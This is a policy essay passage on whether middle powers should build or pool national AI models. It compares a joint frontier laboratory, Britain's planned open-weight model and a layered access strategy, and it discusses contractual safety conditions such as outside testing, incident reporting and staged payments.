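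Publishing the joint model would provoke further resistance. An 80,000 Hours interview with Leicht covers the American objection that companies would have only about four months to sell each frontier model before a free alternative undercut them.

The joint efforts already publicly funded are much smaller, like OpenEuroLLM, or provide computing power instead of a single model. European countries share supercomputers through EuroHPC, and the EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski also point to a supercomputer in India financed by the United Arab Emirates that uses American chips. Leicht would spend roughly 50 times what Galileo had cost when its services began, in a quarter of the time.

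Countries can also pool demand. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers make binding commitments to buy AI from one another, which would give developers their first large customers, steady revenue and data from real use. Several developers would remain, and the buyers could write the same safety requirements into all their contracts.

### A modest British model

Britain is considering a far cheaper option. On 18 November 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published a roadmap for a medium-sized open-weight British model, with a first build planned for late 2027. A month earlier the government's Council for Science and Technology had recommended exploring a publicly governed model for researchers, start-ups and public services, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*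 (2026). The council also wanted Britain to keep its access to the most advanced foreign systems.

A medium-sized model would probably be well behind the frontier by late 2027, too weak to replace a frontier model in demanding work or to add much danger. It would be useful for routine public services, research that needs full access to a model, and training people who could later test more capable ones. Any outside testing would have to finish before the release.

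The council's proposal for one government lead on AI sovereignty could matter as much as the model. Without one, UK-LLM, Cosine's Lumen and a Turing model might compete for the same public compute and few safety specialists. A shared testing team for all three would pool effort without a treaty.

### What pooling does to risk

Pooling spreads the fixed cost of safety testing over more members and lets scarce specialists form complete teams. Its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on what the members would have built separately. In the earlier example, three frontier developers each carry a 1 percent risk, for a total of 3.0 percent. If ten national programmes that would have produced only harmless models instead build one near-frontier laboratory with a 2 percent risk, the total rises to 4.9 percent. If all ten would have reached dangerous capability separately, at 2 percent risk each,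 pooling lowers the total from 20.7 to 4.9 percent.

If each project carries the same risk, pooling therefore lowers the danger only if at least two members would have reached dangerous capability on their own. Few national programmes are close to that today. For most of them, a joint frontier laboratory would replace several weak models with one more serious competitor, and under the race model the existing leaders might then cut safety to stay ahead. Belfield's plan could eventually reduce the number of frontier developers by absorbing the private ones. Until then it might add one, though he wants the pilot to work with leading companies rather than compete with them.

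A joint laboratory would support the case for diversity better than separate national programmes on D3, the premise that national models can stand in for foreign ones. One strong model might replace a frontier model, which ten weak ones could not do. But the laboratory's members would then share a single point of failure, since a hidden flaw in the model or a political quarrel over who may use it would affect them all. Britain, for example, lost access to the encrypted government service of the Galileo satellite system after leaving the EU, even though British companies had helped to build the satellites.

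The other weakness of a joint laboratory is in meeting local needs, since one that answers to a dozen governments will not give priority to a small language such as Cornish. Members could train one base model together and adapt it separately, as the licensed organisations in Belfield's proposal could, but each adaptation would then need its own safety tests.

Governments can get much of the safety benefit of pooling effort without training a joint model. They could share a library of dangerous-capability tests, a team of testers and a confidential store of incident reports. These would reduce duplication without speeding up a race.

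### Leicht's criticism and the layered strategy

Leicht objects mainly to half measures. He assumes that the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on American access. If both are true, he argues, a country must compete at the frontier with the methods known to work, and "Anything else is sovereignty theatre." He criticises, among other things, underfunded European research subsidies and the hope that a new technical approach will make huge amounts of compute unnecessary. He also regards Mistral and Cohere as failed templates for a frontier laboratory. He would spend about $25 billion buying out roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector, keeping the talent but not the companies' structures.

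The argument is conditional, and Leicht does not fully accept its premises. He still considers access deals and mutual dependence with the United States the best hope. His earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, set out how and why middle powers should import frontier systems. He says that readers may take the $500 billion project as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work. Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, presents him as favouring the project. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

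His first assumption holds for demanding work such as cyber defence but not for routine public services. The June order gives some support to his second. "Sovereignty theatre" fairly describes a small national model that a government advertises as a substitute for frontier models, but not one built for Welsh schools.

Leicht is equally doubtful about regulation by middle powers. According to the mapping of twenty jurisdictions, he argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He concludes that these countries should govern how people and companies use AI models, because trying to constrain frontier developers is now counterproductive.

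The mapping's results partly support his view, since middle powers place very few binding duties on the companies that build models. But the European Commission can now enforce the EU's duties on model providers and has begun to question those companies. Asking for information is much easier than fining an American company, so his doubt about enforcement stands until the Commission tries to impose a penalty. His advice also fits national models poorly, because a government that funds a domestic developer can set rules for how it builds its model, and rules about use do little once anyone can download the parameters.

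Woodward and Rogoyski offer what amounts to a reply on sovereignty. They agree that frontier training is out of reach for nearly every country, but argue that states need "never to be helpless", which is far cheaper. Their strategy has several layers:

- guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies
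- data centres at home that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services
- stored copies of open-weight models, with regular tests of the switch to them
- pooled regional computing
- training for people who can evaluate, adapt and operate AI
- ordinary cyber security, such as patching and careful control of passwords

They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one under American jurisdiction and one under Chinese, with an open-weight model as a fallback. They estimate that the domestic data centres would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A country that spent $200 million on the data centres and $10 million on adapting models, plus $50 million a year on testing and talent, would spend $410 million over four years, less than a thousandth of Leicht's budget.

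The American government follows similar advice. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a June 2026 presidential memorandum told national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

The paper suggests that countries secure the guarantees of access by bargaining with strengths such as the Netherlands' chip-making machines and Taiwan's factories, but most countries lack such strengths. The fallback has limits too, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski call a model that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity", so they and Leicht disagree mainly about whether such a model is worth having. It is worth having for most public services. The layered strategy also addresses the critics' concerns better than a joint laboratory would, because it funds testers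 and adds no competitor at the frontier.

### Safety conditions on public money

A government that funds a developer can require safety practices in the contract without waiting for a new law. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) similarly argues that governments should have the authority to audit hundreds of deployed AI systems in public services, and that contracts and regulations should require transparency.

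| Condition | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Outsiders know in advance which results should stop a release | A developer can write good rules and ignore them |
| Outside testing before release | Someone else checks what the model can do | Expensive, and testers find only what they look for |
| Incident reporting | Evidence from real use, including near misses | It comes after the event, and developers may hide failures |

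Of the three, a published framework costs the least, but it achieves little unless someone checks it. Outside testing should get the most money when a model is near the frontier or adapted from a strong open-weight one. Incident reporting suits every programme.

The penalty has to be large enough to matter. Suppose that skipping a test saves a developer C, and that the funder would withhold a payment G with probability q if it found out. If the funder always finds out, the developer has a financial reason to comply only when

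qG > C

If a test costs $2 million and the funder would withhold the money half the time, the payment must exceed $4 million, or 27 percent of GPT-NL's budget. If the funder would withhold the money only one time in ten, the payment must exceed $20 million, which is more than GPT-NL's whole budget. A ministry that has promised voters a national model will be reluctant to stop funding it, so the chance that it would withhold the money may be low. An independent body should therefore decide whether the developer has met the condition.

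Incident reporting needs the opposite treatment. If a developer loses its grant whenever it reports a failure, it will report fewer failures. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and they often avoid a penalty by doing so. An AI funder could copy this by penalising concealment rather than the incident itself. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise recommend protecting developers from liability when they disclose attacks. The duty to report should also cover the organisations that run the tests, given the 19 cases that the AI Security Institute recorded in its own evaluations.

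Britain could try this with Cosine. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) lists cybersecurity and adversarial testing among Lumen's priority uses. The banks and defence companies helping to set its standards have good reason to demand that Lumen keeps their data safe, but less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help someone attack someone else's network. The government would therefore have to ask for those tests itself.

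A funder can no longer threaten to withhold a grant once the developer has spent it, and a failed test comes too late once the developer has published an open-weight model. Paying in stages, with the last instalment due only after outside testers have finished, would preserve the threat until then, and a contract that forbade publication before then would prevent a release before the results are known. A state that took shares in the company, as South Korea plans to do in its frontier project, would have influence for longer, but also a financial interest in an early release.
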